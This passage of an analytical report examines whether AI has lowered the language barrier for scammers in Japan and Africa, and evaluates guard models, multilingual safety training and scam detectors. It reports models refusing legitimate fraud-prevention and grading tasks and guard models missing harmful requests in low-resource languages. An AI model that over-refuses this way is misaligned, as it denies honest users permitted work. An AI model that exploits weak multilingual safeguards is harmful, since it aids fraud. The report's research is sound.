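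*Why They Ignore English Emails* (Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in richer countries. It surveyed 284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese people, none of them native English speakers. Participants were more likely to ignore emails without careful inspection if they were in English rather than their own language, especially if they lacked confidence in English. German and South Korean participants generally followed instructions in native-language emails without inspecting them carefully.

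Weak English gave these people some accidental protection, which a scammer could remove by writing in German or Korean. But *Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, makes clear that participants were responding to imagined scenarios. They may treat real emails differently. The later version also lists reasons why English phishing is hard to judge, including difficulty spotting errors and unnatural wording. People who do read an English email may therefore miss signs they would notice in their own language.

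A message in someone's first language does not always seem trustworthy. In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues showed simulated emails to 400 US residents, 100 each with Mandarin, Korean, Spanish or English as their first language. All were fluent in English, but the native English speakers were at greater risk. The other participants were wary of emails in their own first language. This makes sense in the United States, where few people expect their bank to write in Korean. A local-language message probably helps a scammer most where the supposed sender would normally use that language.

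Very limited English can protect people from phishing or make them more vulnerable to it. In *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) ran a phishing test with African refugees, African students and US-born students. Limited English led refugees to ignore phishing emails or fail to recognise them. The study included only 19 refugees, too few to establish how common each response was.

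### A trial that varies both author and language

No published trial appears to have varied author and language independently. Czybik and colleagues came closest, with German or English emails written by people or models, but they did not choose the language at random or report results by language. The model's generic email contained both languages.

The simplest suitable trial would have four groups. Recipients who read both languages would be randomly assigned an email by a person or a model, in English or the local language, with the same story and supposed sender. If $p$ is the click rate in each group, the quantity of interest is

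$$I = (p_{\text{model, local}} - p_{\text{person, local}}) - (p_{\text{model, English}} - p_{\text{person, English}})$$

Suppose that 10% of recipients click on an English email whether a person or a model wrote it, while in the local language 20% click on the person's email and 25% on the model's. Switching to the local language then adds 10 points for the person and 15 for the model. The difference, $I$, is 5 points, which is the extra advantage of using a model in that language.

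With click rates near 10%, such a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 4,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an $I$ of 5 points. Detecting an $I$ of 3 points would take about 12,500 people in all.

The choice of human author would matter as much as the trial's size. Some scammers can afford to hire a skilled native speaker, while others write from abroad with ordinary translation software. A model might deceive no more people than the native speaker but many more than the scammer using translation software, so the trial should include both. It should also cover at least one language that models write well and one that they write badly, because a result in German may not hold in Igala.

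As well as clicks, the researchers should record how many recipients report the email and how many enter harmless test data on the page it links to. For romance baiting and investment fraud, they would need a version of Gressel and colleagues' week of chat in more than one language, with both chat partners making the same request.

The fourth premise of the safety-gap view is that easier access to local-language text means more victims. This premise would gain support if messages written by the model clearly fooled more people than messages from whoever the scammer would otherwise use. If local-language emails fooled more people no matter who wrote them, fluent text would still be useful to scammers, but refusals would protect people only where scammers had no other way to get it.

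## Whether AI has increased fraud outside English-speaking markets

Trials can show whether a message deceives people, but measuring whether people are losing more money requires records of real fraud. If AI removed a language barrier, fraud should have grown most in countries whose languages foreign scammers could seldom write. Japan seems to be such a country. Phishing there surged in 2025, about two years after chatbots could write good Japanese but only a few months after a new set of phishing tools appeared.

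### Scam emails aimed at Japan

The security firm Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May*, 81.4% of those Proofpoint analysed were aimed at Japanese speakers. However, the firm analysed only the 240 million emails that contained sender data. The 81.4% therefore represents about 195 million emails, and the targets of the other 530 million are unknown. Japan's share of the whole could be anywhere between

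$$\frac{195}{770}\approx 25\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{195+530}{770}\approx 94\%$$

Either extreme is unlikely, but the emails with sender data may not be typical of the rest. Proofpoint also sells email security, so it benefits from alarming figures, and it sees only about a quarter of the world's email, by its own estimate. The number of emails also doesn't measure the number of victims, since a single campaign can send tens of millions of emails.

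Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan credits generative AI with breaking the language barrier, as did Ryan Kalember when he spoke to The Record. Neither estimated how many of the emails a model had written.

The timing fits their explanation poorly. By Proofpoint's count, scam email began to rise sharply around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. It was still at 100 to 200 million a month before 2025, when it passed 500 million. Chatbots that write good Japanese had been widely available since 2023, so they do not explain the timing of this jump. Proofpoint had also reported high-volume phishing in Japanese as early as 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Kalember's account of a barrier that lasted until language models arrived.

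Other counts show no such jump. APWG (2026), an industry group that tracks phishing, observed 3.8 million attacks worldwide in 2025, only 1% more than in 2024. APWG counts attacks and Proofpoint counts messages, so both figures could be right if each attack involved far more emails than before.

### A phishing kit and copied emails

The main rival explanation is CoGUI, a phishing kit (ready-made software for running fake login pages). Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* describes campaigns that mostly imitated Amazon, but also the payment app PayPay, the retailer Rakuten, banks and Japan's tax agency. CoGUI checks the location, browser language and device of anyone who follows the link in an email. It shows the fake page to people who match the target profile and sends everyone else to the real company's site, which helps hide the fraud from security researchers.

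The CoGUI kit had been in use since at least October 2024, and Proofpoint counted more than 172 million messages from its campaigns in January 2025. If Proofpoint saw about 500 million scam emails worldwide that month, CoGUI accounted for roughly a third of them.

Proofpoint thinks that several groups use CoGUI and that they probably speak Chinese. Sota said that most scam emails aimed at Japan involved a Chinese-language program, very probably CoGUI, and that the number of these emails fell sharply around the Lunar New Year. This drop suggests that the work still depended on people. Sota also said that a foreign government might be leading the attacks, but the drop is also consistent with ordinary criminals taking time off for the holiday.

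The CoGUI kit supplies the fake pages and controls who sees them, but scammers still have to produce an email in Japanese. A chatbot could write it, though they may not need one. FORSMILE's *証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, relays a warning from the Council of Anti-Phishing Japan that scammers often make phishing emails by copying genuine ones. A copied notice has the right level of politeness because the company's own staff wrote the original.

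Copying is much less useful in romance baiting or fake customer support, where the scammer has to answer whatever the victim writes. AI may therefore matter more in those frauds than in the mass phishing that dominates Japan's email figures.

Even if chatbots wrote most of the emails, weaker refusals in Japanese are unlikely to be the cause. In the AI safety institutes' exercise, the larger agent refused openly fraudulent requests almost as often in Japanese as in English.

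### Hijacked brokerage accounts

Japan's Financial Services Agency (金融庁) publishes monthly counts of unauthorised logins to online brokerage accounts, and of cases in which the intruder went on to trade, in its table *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026). The October 2026 figures come from the agency's November update, as reported by FORSMILE and in 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件* (2026).

| Month | Unauthorised logins | Cases with fraudulent trades | Value of shares sold |
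|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 97 | 34 | ¥0.08 billion |
| March 2025 | 2,321 | 935 | ¥17.5 billion |
| April 2025 | 5,484 | 3,027 | ¥162.5 billion |
| May 2025 | 3,404 | 2,440 | ¥115.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 382 | 116 | ¥2.3 billion |
| June 2026 | 160 | 102 | ¥0.7 billion |
| October 2026 | 168 | 139 | ¥4.8 billion |

From January 2025 to October 2026, intruders sold about ¥442 billion of shares (roughly $3 billion) and bought about ¥387 billion. These amounts are the value of the trades, not customers' losses. If an intruder sells ¥10 million of a customer's shares and spends ¥9 million on another company's, the agency records both amounts. The customer's loss depends on what the new shares are worth and whether the remaining cash is still in the account.

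Some published totals add sales and purchases together, which makes the losses look even larger. The security firm Trend Micro does this in *多要素認証の必須化後も減っていない「証券口座乗っ取り」の現状*, which reports ¥524 billion of fraudulent trading for the first five months of 2025.

Cases involving fraudulent trades in Japan rose 89-fold between February and April 2025. Chatbots' Japanese did not improve nearly that much in those two months. By December, the number of cases had fallen 96% from its peak, even though models had kept improving.

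The CoGUI kit fits this pattern better. Proofpoint saw more finance-themed CoGUI campaigns in April 2025, the peak month for fraudulent trades, though it could not confirm that the kit was used in the thefts. The campaigns it observed did not collect the extra login codes that many sites require, so they would have become less effective as brokerages made such checks compulsory.

*証券口座への不正アクセス・不正取引への対応*, by Japan's Financial Services Agency (金融庁), attributes the surge to login details stolen through fake brokerage websites and similar means, and does not mention AI. Trend Micro reports similar attacks in Europe, the United States and several Asian countries, including South Korea and Vietnam, before the wave in Japan. The language barrier may have delayed the attacks on Japan, although Korean and Vietnamese are hardly easier than Japanese for a foreign gang to write.

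AI may still have contributed. If chatbots made Japan easier to reach and a kit later made it profitable, the thefts would follow the timing of the kit, so the monthly figures cannot separate the two effects.

Fraudulent trades rose again from 3 cases in September 2026 to 139 in October. On 17 November, the Council of Anti-Phishing Japan warned that it was receiving more reports of phishing in brokerages' names. Some of the emails said that passkeys, a more secure way to log in, were becoming compulsory, and others posed as warnings about fraud. Brokerages really are introducing stricter logins, so customers cannot tell from an email's subject whether it is fake. The Council had received no reports of such emails in September, so a link with October's fraudulent trades is plausible, but the agency has not said what caused the increase.

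Losses from bank fraud do not suggest that Japanese consumers became easier to cheat in general. China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026) cites a National Police Agency figure of ¥10.4 billion for losses from fraudulent online transfers, up ¥1.7 billion in a year. Companies' losses more than quadrupled to about ¥4.7 billion, so individuals' losses must have fallen, from at least ¥7.5 billion to about ¥5.7 billion, in the same year that phishing emails reached a record. Criminals may have moved from people's bank accounts to their brokerage accounts, but fluent emails alone would not explain that move.

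### South African scams are still mostly in English

Language may still be a barrier for scammers in South Africa. Gibson (2026) writes in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu* that the next scam message to reach a South African's phone will almost certainly be in English. Only 8.7% of the population, or 5.4 million people, speak mainly English at home. IsiZulu has 15.1 million speakers and isiXhosa has 10.1 million.

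The article draws largely on Anna Collard of KnowBe4, a firm that sells security training. Collard thinks criminals can easily get good business English from a free chatbot but cannot yet sound like "your aunt in Mthatha". Gibson cites AfroBench, a test of leading models in 64 African languages, as evidence that models are weaker in these languages.

Scammers have a simpler reason to use English in South Africa. It is the language of banking, employment and government there, and many people read it comfortably whatever they speak at home. A Japanese bank, by contrast, would normally write in Japanese. A fake bank message in isiZulu might look odder than one in English, just as immigrants in the United States were made wary by messages in their first language. Scammers might therefore keep using English in South Africa even if every model wrote perfect isiZulu.

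This case does not fit the safety-gap view well. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with harmful requests most often in isiZulu, but if Gibson is right, isiZulu scam messages are still rare three years later. That would mean weak refusals did not lead to many scams in the language, perhaps because the models wrote it badly or scammers had little use for it. However, Gibson's statement is a prediction, not a count of messages, and it may not apply to private chats.

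The language barrier does not stop local criminals either. Gibson points out that a scam centre in Johannesburg or Durban can employ native speakers of isiZulu and Afrikaans. In INTERPOL's survey of 36 African countries, 72% reported organised scam centres, with the highest concentration in southern and western Africa. Collard expects the barrier to weaken each year as models improve. A Microsoft security adviser told a briefing in October 2025 that attackers were already using AI to adapt phishing to local languages in Africa.

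### How agencies decide that AI was involved

Official figures on AI and fraud rely on very different definitions:

| Source | What it counts | How it decides that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints and reported losses | The complaint refers to AI |
| INTERPOL, Africa | Answers to a survey of countries | Officials judge how often they see AI in cases |
| Consumer Federation of America | Estimated US losses | It appears to scale up the FBI's figure |
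| Japan's Financial Services Agency | Hijacked brokerage accounts | It has no AI category |

The FBI introduced an "AI Related" label in 2025. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported for all internet crime. Investment fraud made up 71% of the labelled losses. These are the shares for the five kinds of fraud covered here, using the closest FBI categories:

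| Kind of fraud | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of the category's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Task scams | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance baiting | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |

These shares could be too low. Someone who chatted with a model for weeks may believe they were talking to a person, and a victim who reads a fluent email cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, citing the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses. But that gap would also exist if the other losses did not involve AI.

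The shares could also be too high, because a complaint can mention AI even if the scammers never used it. One CoGUI email offered an "AI Investment Strategy" for a crisis over tariffs. An American who lost money to a similar offer might well mention AI when complaining to the FBI, even if a person wrote the whole message. The label also covers cloned voices and fake videos, which have little to do with how well a model writes a language. The true share of losses in which scammers used AI could therefore be higher or lower than 4.3%.

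The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud caused $6.3 billion in losses, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation also estimates that the true cost of all online crime is about 7.1 times what victims report to the FBI. Multiplying the $893 million in reported losses from AI-enabled fraud by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so this figure probably contains no new evidence about AI.

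### The 55% figure for Africa

INTERPOL (2026) states in a press release that AI is enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* repeats the figure as a share of all reported digital crime.

The underlying survey does not seem to support that. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) breaks the 55% into 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". A single case cannot involve AI occasionally, so these are almost certainly answers to a question about how often officials see AI in cybercrime. They also match whole numbers of the 36 countries that replied:

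$$\frac{17}{36}\approx 47\%, \qquad \frac{3}{36}\approx 8\%$$

If so, officials in about 20 countries see AI used at least occasionally, and those in only three see it used frequently. These figures are consistent with AI playing a part in a small minority of cases.

The officials may also lack the expertise to judge. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensics units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and INTERPOL notes that most frontline investigators have no training in recognising AI-generated content. The report is about cybercrime in general, including sexual extortion, fake identities and malware. In one of its examples, a fake video of a prominent Ugandan promoted an investment scheme and led to losses of more than $2 million. A model's refusal to write text in a local language would not have prevented that fraud.

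Infosecurity Magazine also reports that African cybercrime losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. INTERPOL thinks AI contributed, but the increase does not show how much, because better reporting or more scam centres could also have raised the total.

### AI's share of losses

Even a perfect count of the frauds that involved AI would not show how much AI added to losses. Let $u$ be the share of losses that comes from frauds in which scammers used AI, and $k$ the factor by which AI raised the takings from those frauds. The share of all losses that would not have happened without AI is then

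$$A = u\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If half of all losses involved AI, and AI raised the takings from those scams by a quarter, $A$ would be 10%. If every scammer used AI but none took more money because of it, $A$ would be zero. The FBI's label and INTERPOL's survey are both poor measures of $u$.

INTERPOL (2026) also claims that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but this is not a direct estimate of $k$. Scam operations that use AI may be larger and better organised than those that do not, and a comparison of their profits would also reflect those differences. AI can also raise profit without increasing victims' losses, just by cutting the wage bill.

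In the United States, victims reported losing $893 million in 2025 to frauds that they connected with AI. The available figures do not allow a reliable estimate of AI's share of fraud losses in Japan or Africa. AI may well have made it easier for foreign scammers to use Japanese, but the data do not show that it caused the 2025 surge.

Monthly counts of scam messages by language, going back to before 2022 and labelled by phishing kit, would allow a better test of AI's effect. In an invented example, scam emails in Japanese rise from 20 million to 100 million a month, while those in English rise from 50 million to 100 million. The fivefold rise in Japanese looks as if it happened because AI helped scammers write in the language. But if 60 million of the new Japanese emails came from one kit, the rest only doubled, as the English ones did. Excluding the kit's emails could understate AI's effect,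 since its users might have been able to target people in Japan only because a chatbot wrote their emails.

Researchers could compare reported phishing emails with the genuine notices that companies send. If most were near-copies, the scammers had little need for a model. For longer scams, police could match chats on seized phones with AI companies' account records and victims' payments. That would show which messages a model wrote or translated, and in what language the scammers made their requests. Complaint forms could also include a question about which language the scammer used, so that researchers could compare losses among, say, isiZulu and English speakers over time.

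## Which defences work across languages

A fake bank message can fail at several points. A model may refuse to write it, or a guard model may block the request. An email service or phone may warn the recipient. An AI company, a messaging app or a bank may notice the accounts behind it. These defences rely on different information, and their mistakes affect different honest people.

| Defence | What it examines | Fraud it can stop | Honest people it may hinder |
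|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The request and the conversation | Requests that reveal their purpose | Bank staff, translators, researchers |
| Guard model | A request or an answer | The same, where a company runs one | The same |
| Message screening | The message that arrives | Recognisable scams, whoever wrote them | Senders of genuine notices, and their customers |
| Account monitoring | Behaviour over time and across accounts | Organised operations | Firms that hold many similar conversations |

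### Guard models in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. For each African language, Grok 3 invented about 500 local scenarios, and native speakers checked whether these were plausible. Grok 3 then wrote two harmless and two harmful English requests for each scenario. Three native speakers labelled every request as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on nearly 99%. Annotators corrected machine translations of the requests. The test used about 1,000 requests per language, all from scenarios not in the training data.

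The results are not broken out for fraud, which shares a category with drugs, smuggling and tax evasion. The harmless and harmful requests are probably also easy to tell apart, because the researchers told Grok 3 to make one kind benign and the other highly dangerous. In a scenario about fake fundraising for refugees, the harmless request asks how to register a charity, which is an easier test than a genuine appeal for donations would be.

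The researchers scored each model with a measure called $F_1$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For harmful requests, $P$ is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model flags. The researchers calculated $F_1$ separately for harmful and harmless requests, then took a weighted average. About half of the requests are harmful, so tossing a coin would score about 50%, and flagging every request would score about 33%.

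Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, little better than chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly let harmful requests through, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. General-purpose models usually did better, and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%.

The guards' results support the safety-gap view, since a company that relied on one of the guards would protect speakers of these languages poorly. AfriqueQwen's score fits the language-ability view, because developers had improved its ability in African languages.

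*SEALGuard* (2025) describes a test with 80,601 harmful requests in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, in which existing guards also generally caught fewer requests outside English. Llama Guard 1B was an exception, but it caught only about 45% of the requests, both in English and in the other languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much in translation, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. English-only tests revealed neither problem.

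### Refusing well and answering badly

Azime and colleagues also examined how models answered the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol graded about 2,500 answers per model on how well they handled risk and how well they were written. A model earned a high safety score by refusing harmful requests clearly and helping with harmless ones. These are some of the scores out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
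|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in the African languages as in English, which is evidence against a large safety gap between languages in the newest commercial models. The judge model came from the same company, which may have biased its labels in Luna's favour. However, people who reviewed samples of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of them.

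Fraudsters would not necessarily get far more usable messages from Llama 3.1 8B in these languages, even though its safety score fell by 44 points. The grading rules gave no safety credit to answers that were harmless only because they were garbled, and most of Llama's answers in these languages were very poor. The researchers call such cases "incidental non-assistance". They protect people from fraud only until the model's language improves, as the language-ability view would predict, and until then the model is also of little use to honest speakers.

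### Safety training in more languages

Further training in the relevant languages can make models safer. Azime and colleagues trained two small models on about 46,000 examples that paired harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful ones with refusals. The safety score in African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7 for Tiny Aya Earth and from 50.5 to 73.9 for AfriqueQwen3.5 4B.

The format of the training examples strongly affected the results. When the researchers trained AfriqueQwen to label the request and name the type of harm before answering, its score fell to 38.5. Even the successful training lowered AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding from 58.2 to 47.8. Grok 3 wrote the requests for both training and testing, so the gains may be smaller on requests from real users.

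A guard with 270 million parameters, also trained on the same data, roughly matched much larger models. It still did better in English, but its small size would make it cheap for an African bank or phone company to run.

Multilingual safety training can reduce how often a model refuses harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested the open model Apertus in 17 languages, including Albanian and Finnish. Before the training, Apertus refused between 5.2% and 22.1% of harmless requests, depending on the language. Afterwards, it refused no more than 0.9% in any of them. Llama's highest rate fell from 25.0% to 4.9%. Refusal rates also fell in languages that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, such as Armenian and Basque.

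These results support the safety-gap view that developers can narrow the gap. Retraining may not be necessary, since the internal repair in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* also restored many refusals. These defences help little when a scammer asks only for a friendly message or a translation.

### A guard that flagged every Farsi fraud prompt

As a small check in the joint exercise by AI safety institutes, Canada's team gave the exercise's prompts to the 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model. According to Seah and colleagues, it flagged all the Farsi fraud prompts and nearly all the Telugu ones. It also flagged 96.5% of the prompts about sensitive information in each language. The team suggests such a guard could screen requests before they reach an agent.

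This result is striking because the guard's developers trained and tested it on English data, according to *Granite Guardian* (2024). But the check does not show that the guard can tell fraud from honest requests in Farsi. In 13 of the exercise's 77 fraud tasks, the user's own request was harmless.

A guard that flagged every Farsi sentence would also have scored 100%, so the score doesn't show whether this guard can tell fraudulent requests from harmless ones. Canada's team may have checked all 77 prompts, in which case the guard wrongly flagged the 13 harmless ones, or only the 64 fraudulent ones, in which case the test couldn't reveal false alarms. Many guards in Azime and colleagues' test did flag too much in languages they handled poorly.

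The result counts against one version of the safety-gap view, that models cannot detect fraud in these languages at all. To find out whether the guard is practical, testers would need to run it on real notices from Iranian banks and ordinary customer questions. The company using it could then adjust the score at which it blocks a request, which Granite Guardian allows.

### When honest requests look like fraud

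A bank that warns customers about a scam has to describe it. The warning may name the bank, mention a threat to the customer's account and ask the customer to call a number, as scam messages do. A court interpreter may need an exact translation of a message used to cheat someone, so the request contains a real scam.

If an honest request and a fraudulent one have identical wording, any rule based on wording must treat them the same. Suppose bank staff ask for a certain kind of account notice 50 times for every time a scammer does. A model that refuses all these requests refuses 50 honest ones to stop one scammer, who can try elsewhere. This supports the ordinary-request view in every language.

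Computer security is a close comparison. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of similar requests without them, and the difference remained even when users said they had permission. Models could likewise refuse a bank's fraud team more often when its requests include the word "phishing".

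The words that trigger a mistaken refusal can differ between languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to rewrite hateful text without the abuse. Swear words appeared in over 30% of the Spanish texts that Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused, but in only 2% to 7% of the German, Korean and Chinese ones. Making the model less sensitive to swearing might therefore help Spanish speakers but do little for Korean speakers.

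Azime and colleagues found over-refusal while testing several models as possible judges. Grading answers is a legitimate task even when the original request was harmful. Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 10.8% of its judgements on harmless requests in African languages, compared with 3.4% in English. With about 350 judgements in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed all their judgements on harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's extra caution in African languages is the opposite of what the safety-gap view predicts, and it would hinder anyone using the model to review fraud reports.

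Models seldom refuse ordinary questions. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of medical questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Over-refusal mainly affects people whose honest work, such as fraud prevention, resembles wrongdoing.

### Screening an inbox in Bangla

Screening on the recipient's side can be used no matter who wrote a message, but *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* shows that it can work badly outside English. The researchers translated 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and asked three models to classify them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla.

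Multiplying each false-alarm rate by 1,000 gives the number of wrong warnings to expect in an inbox of 1,000 legitimate messages:

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 306 | 171 | 247 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 129 | 141 | 141 |
| Grok-3 | 241 | 441 | 447 | 412 |

The sample was small, but the difference between Claude's English and Bangla results is too large to be chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are 9 to 59 wrong warnings in English and 242 to 379 in Bangla. GPT-4o's results in the two languages differ by five emails out of 170, which could easily be chance.

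Now suppose the inbox also contains 10 phishing emails. Let $m$ be the number of legitimate emails, $f$ the false-alarm rate, $n$ the number of phishing emails and $r$ the share of them that the model catches. The share of warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{nr}{nr+mf}$$

In English, Claude caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails, and about 9 of its 33 warnings would be correct (27%). In Bangla it caught all 9, but only 10 of its 316 warnings would be correct (about 3%). A Bangla reader would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the email service hid flagged messages instead, the reader would lose nearly a third of their legitimate mail.

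Bangla readers get worse protection here, which fits the safety-gap view, although the models' error was flagging harmless text too often rather than helping too readily. Translation may be partly to blame. One of the study's prompts included an instruction to look for grammatical or stylistic irregularities, which a translated email may well contain. Emails that Bangla speakers wrote themselves might cause fewer false alarms. Training on local examples can also help, as it did for the Japanese phishing detectors that Meléndez and colleagues tested.

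The researchers also tested whether polishing makes phishing harder to catch. They had GPT-4o rewrite 189 English phishing emails in professional language. GPT-4o then missed 8 of the rewritten emails, Claude missed 24 and Grok-3 missed none, partly because Grok-3 flags so many messages. The models had already recognised the original emails, so detection could easily get worse but had little room to improve. Still, the result suggests that fluent text gives scammers a modest advantage over some detectors.

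### Asking a model for advice in Chinese and English

In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can protect someone who asks it for advice. Starting with 146 real fraud cases, they had DeepSeek-R1 write scam messages, job offers and social media posts, half in Chinese and half in English. If the model being tested asked for more details, it received up to three further versions, which added official-looking information, then urgency, then emotional pressure. The model succeeded if it identified the fraud before the end.

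The 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the fraud in 92.6% of cases and GLM-3-Turbo in 38.9%. All except ByteDance's Doubao did better in English than in Chinese, and the difference was especially large for the Llama models. A shortage of training text cannot explain this result, because Chinese has plenty. Uneven development or testing would fit the result better, as the safety-gap view would suggest.

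A model's role often mattered more than the language. GPT-4o identified 76.7% of the fake job offers when it acted as an assistant, but 1.3% when it responded as the recipient. An agent that applies for jobs on someone's behalf may therefore need separate protection in any language.

The grading weakens the comparison between languages in two ways. In a check of only 50 answers per language, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels 76% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The judge also counted answers as successful if they used words such as "suspicious" or "risk". The test contained no genuine messages, so a model that warned people about everything would have scored very well.

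### Scam texts that people posted on Reddit

Detection is unreliable even in English. Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges from screenshots posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked four models whether each exchange was a scam, using a simple question an ordinary person might ask. For comparison, they used a large set of ordinary conversations.

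| Model | Scams missed | Ordinary conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | Relatively few |
| Mistral Fraud | Fewer than GPT-5 | 60.2% |

Mistral Fraud, a model trained specifically to detect fraud, would wrongly flag about 600 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, while Llama 3.3 would wrongly flag about five. But these conversations were chats on general topics, without delivery notices or bank warnings, so Llama would probably make more mistakes in a real inbox.

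All four models had the most trouble recognising wrong-number scams, which open with a greeting and develop according to the target's replies. They recognised fake delivery and road-toll notices much more easily. Moderation tools also failed to recognise romance-baiting chats. Both findings support the ordinary-request view.

Microsoft's service for GPT-5 also refused to judge 6,149 of the scam messages because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. OpenAI estimates that people paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT millions of times a month. A refusal could leave some of them without a warning when a scammer has become abusive.

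The study cannot show how the models would do in other languages. Lu and colleagues removed non-English text, which was under 1% of what they collected, since Reddit's users are mostly English speakers in North America.

### Signals that one conversation lacks

A message that says "How was your day?" is harmless if one person sends it to a friend. It looks different if the same account is sending it to 200 strangers under a dozen names. The companies involved in a scam each see part of that pattern:

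| Company | What it may see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Linked accounts that translate many private chats or use conflicting identities | Whether a target received the message or paid |
| Messaging app | A new account that contacts hundreds of strangers, and reports from recipients | Which model wrote the text, or the text itself if it is encrypted |
| Phone company | Many similar texts from a group of numbers | Conversations that move to an app |
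| Bank | First-time payments from many people into one account | What persuaded them to pay |

Several of these signals do not depend on language. For example, a link to a fake bank is the same in a Bangla message as in an English one. But these signals help only if someone collects them. Lu and colleagues extracted 31,288 links from the scam exchanges and looked them up on VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 security tools. VirusTotal had never analysed 71% of the links, and 64% of the rest had never been flagged by any tool.

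Phone numbers and repeated scripts can also connect separate messages. More than half of the numbers that Lu and colleagues found in one road-toll scam had a Philippine country code, though scammers can fake a number's origin. Delivery scams were often nearly identical apart from the courier's name. But less than 5% of the messages followed such rigid scripts, and romance scams rarely did, so comparing texts would miss many of the most expensive frauds.

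Sharing information makes weak signals more useful. If two signals are independent of each other among scammers and among honest users, they combine as follows:

$$\text{odds of fraud after both} = \text{odds before}\times L_1\times L_2$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are how many times as common each signal is among scammers as among honest users. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts that translate private chats belongs to a scammer. An AI company notices conflicting identities, which are 20 times as common among scammers, and this raises the chance of fraud to about 2%. A messaging app has complaints from recipients, which are 50 times as common among scammers and would alone raise the chance to about 5%. Together, the two signals raise it to 50%.

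Neither company could reasonably ban the account on its own evidence, but together they would have good reason to investigate. Sharing evidence also makes it harder for a scammer banned by one company to switch to another company's model. After Meta or WhatsApp passed on information, OpenAI found two of the scam networks it has described publicly.

The drawback is that companies would have to exchange phone numbers, payment details or other identifiers, including those of honest customers. A translation agency or a shop's support team may look unusual for innocent reasons, and a mistaken match could shut it out of several services at once. Language can also limit what gets shared. If few Kinyarwanda speakers report scams, or the app has nobody who can read their reports, the complaints in this example never reach the AI company.

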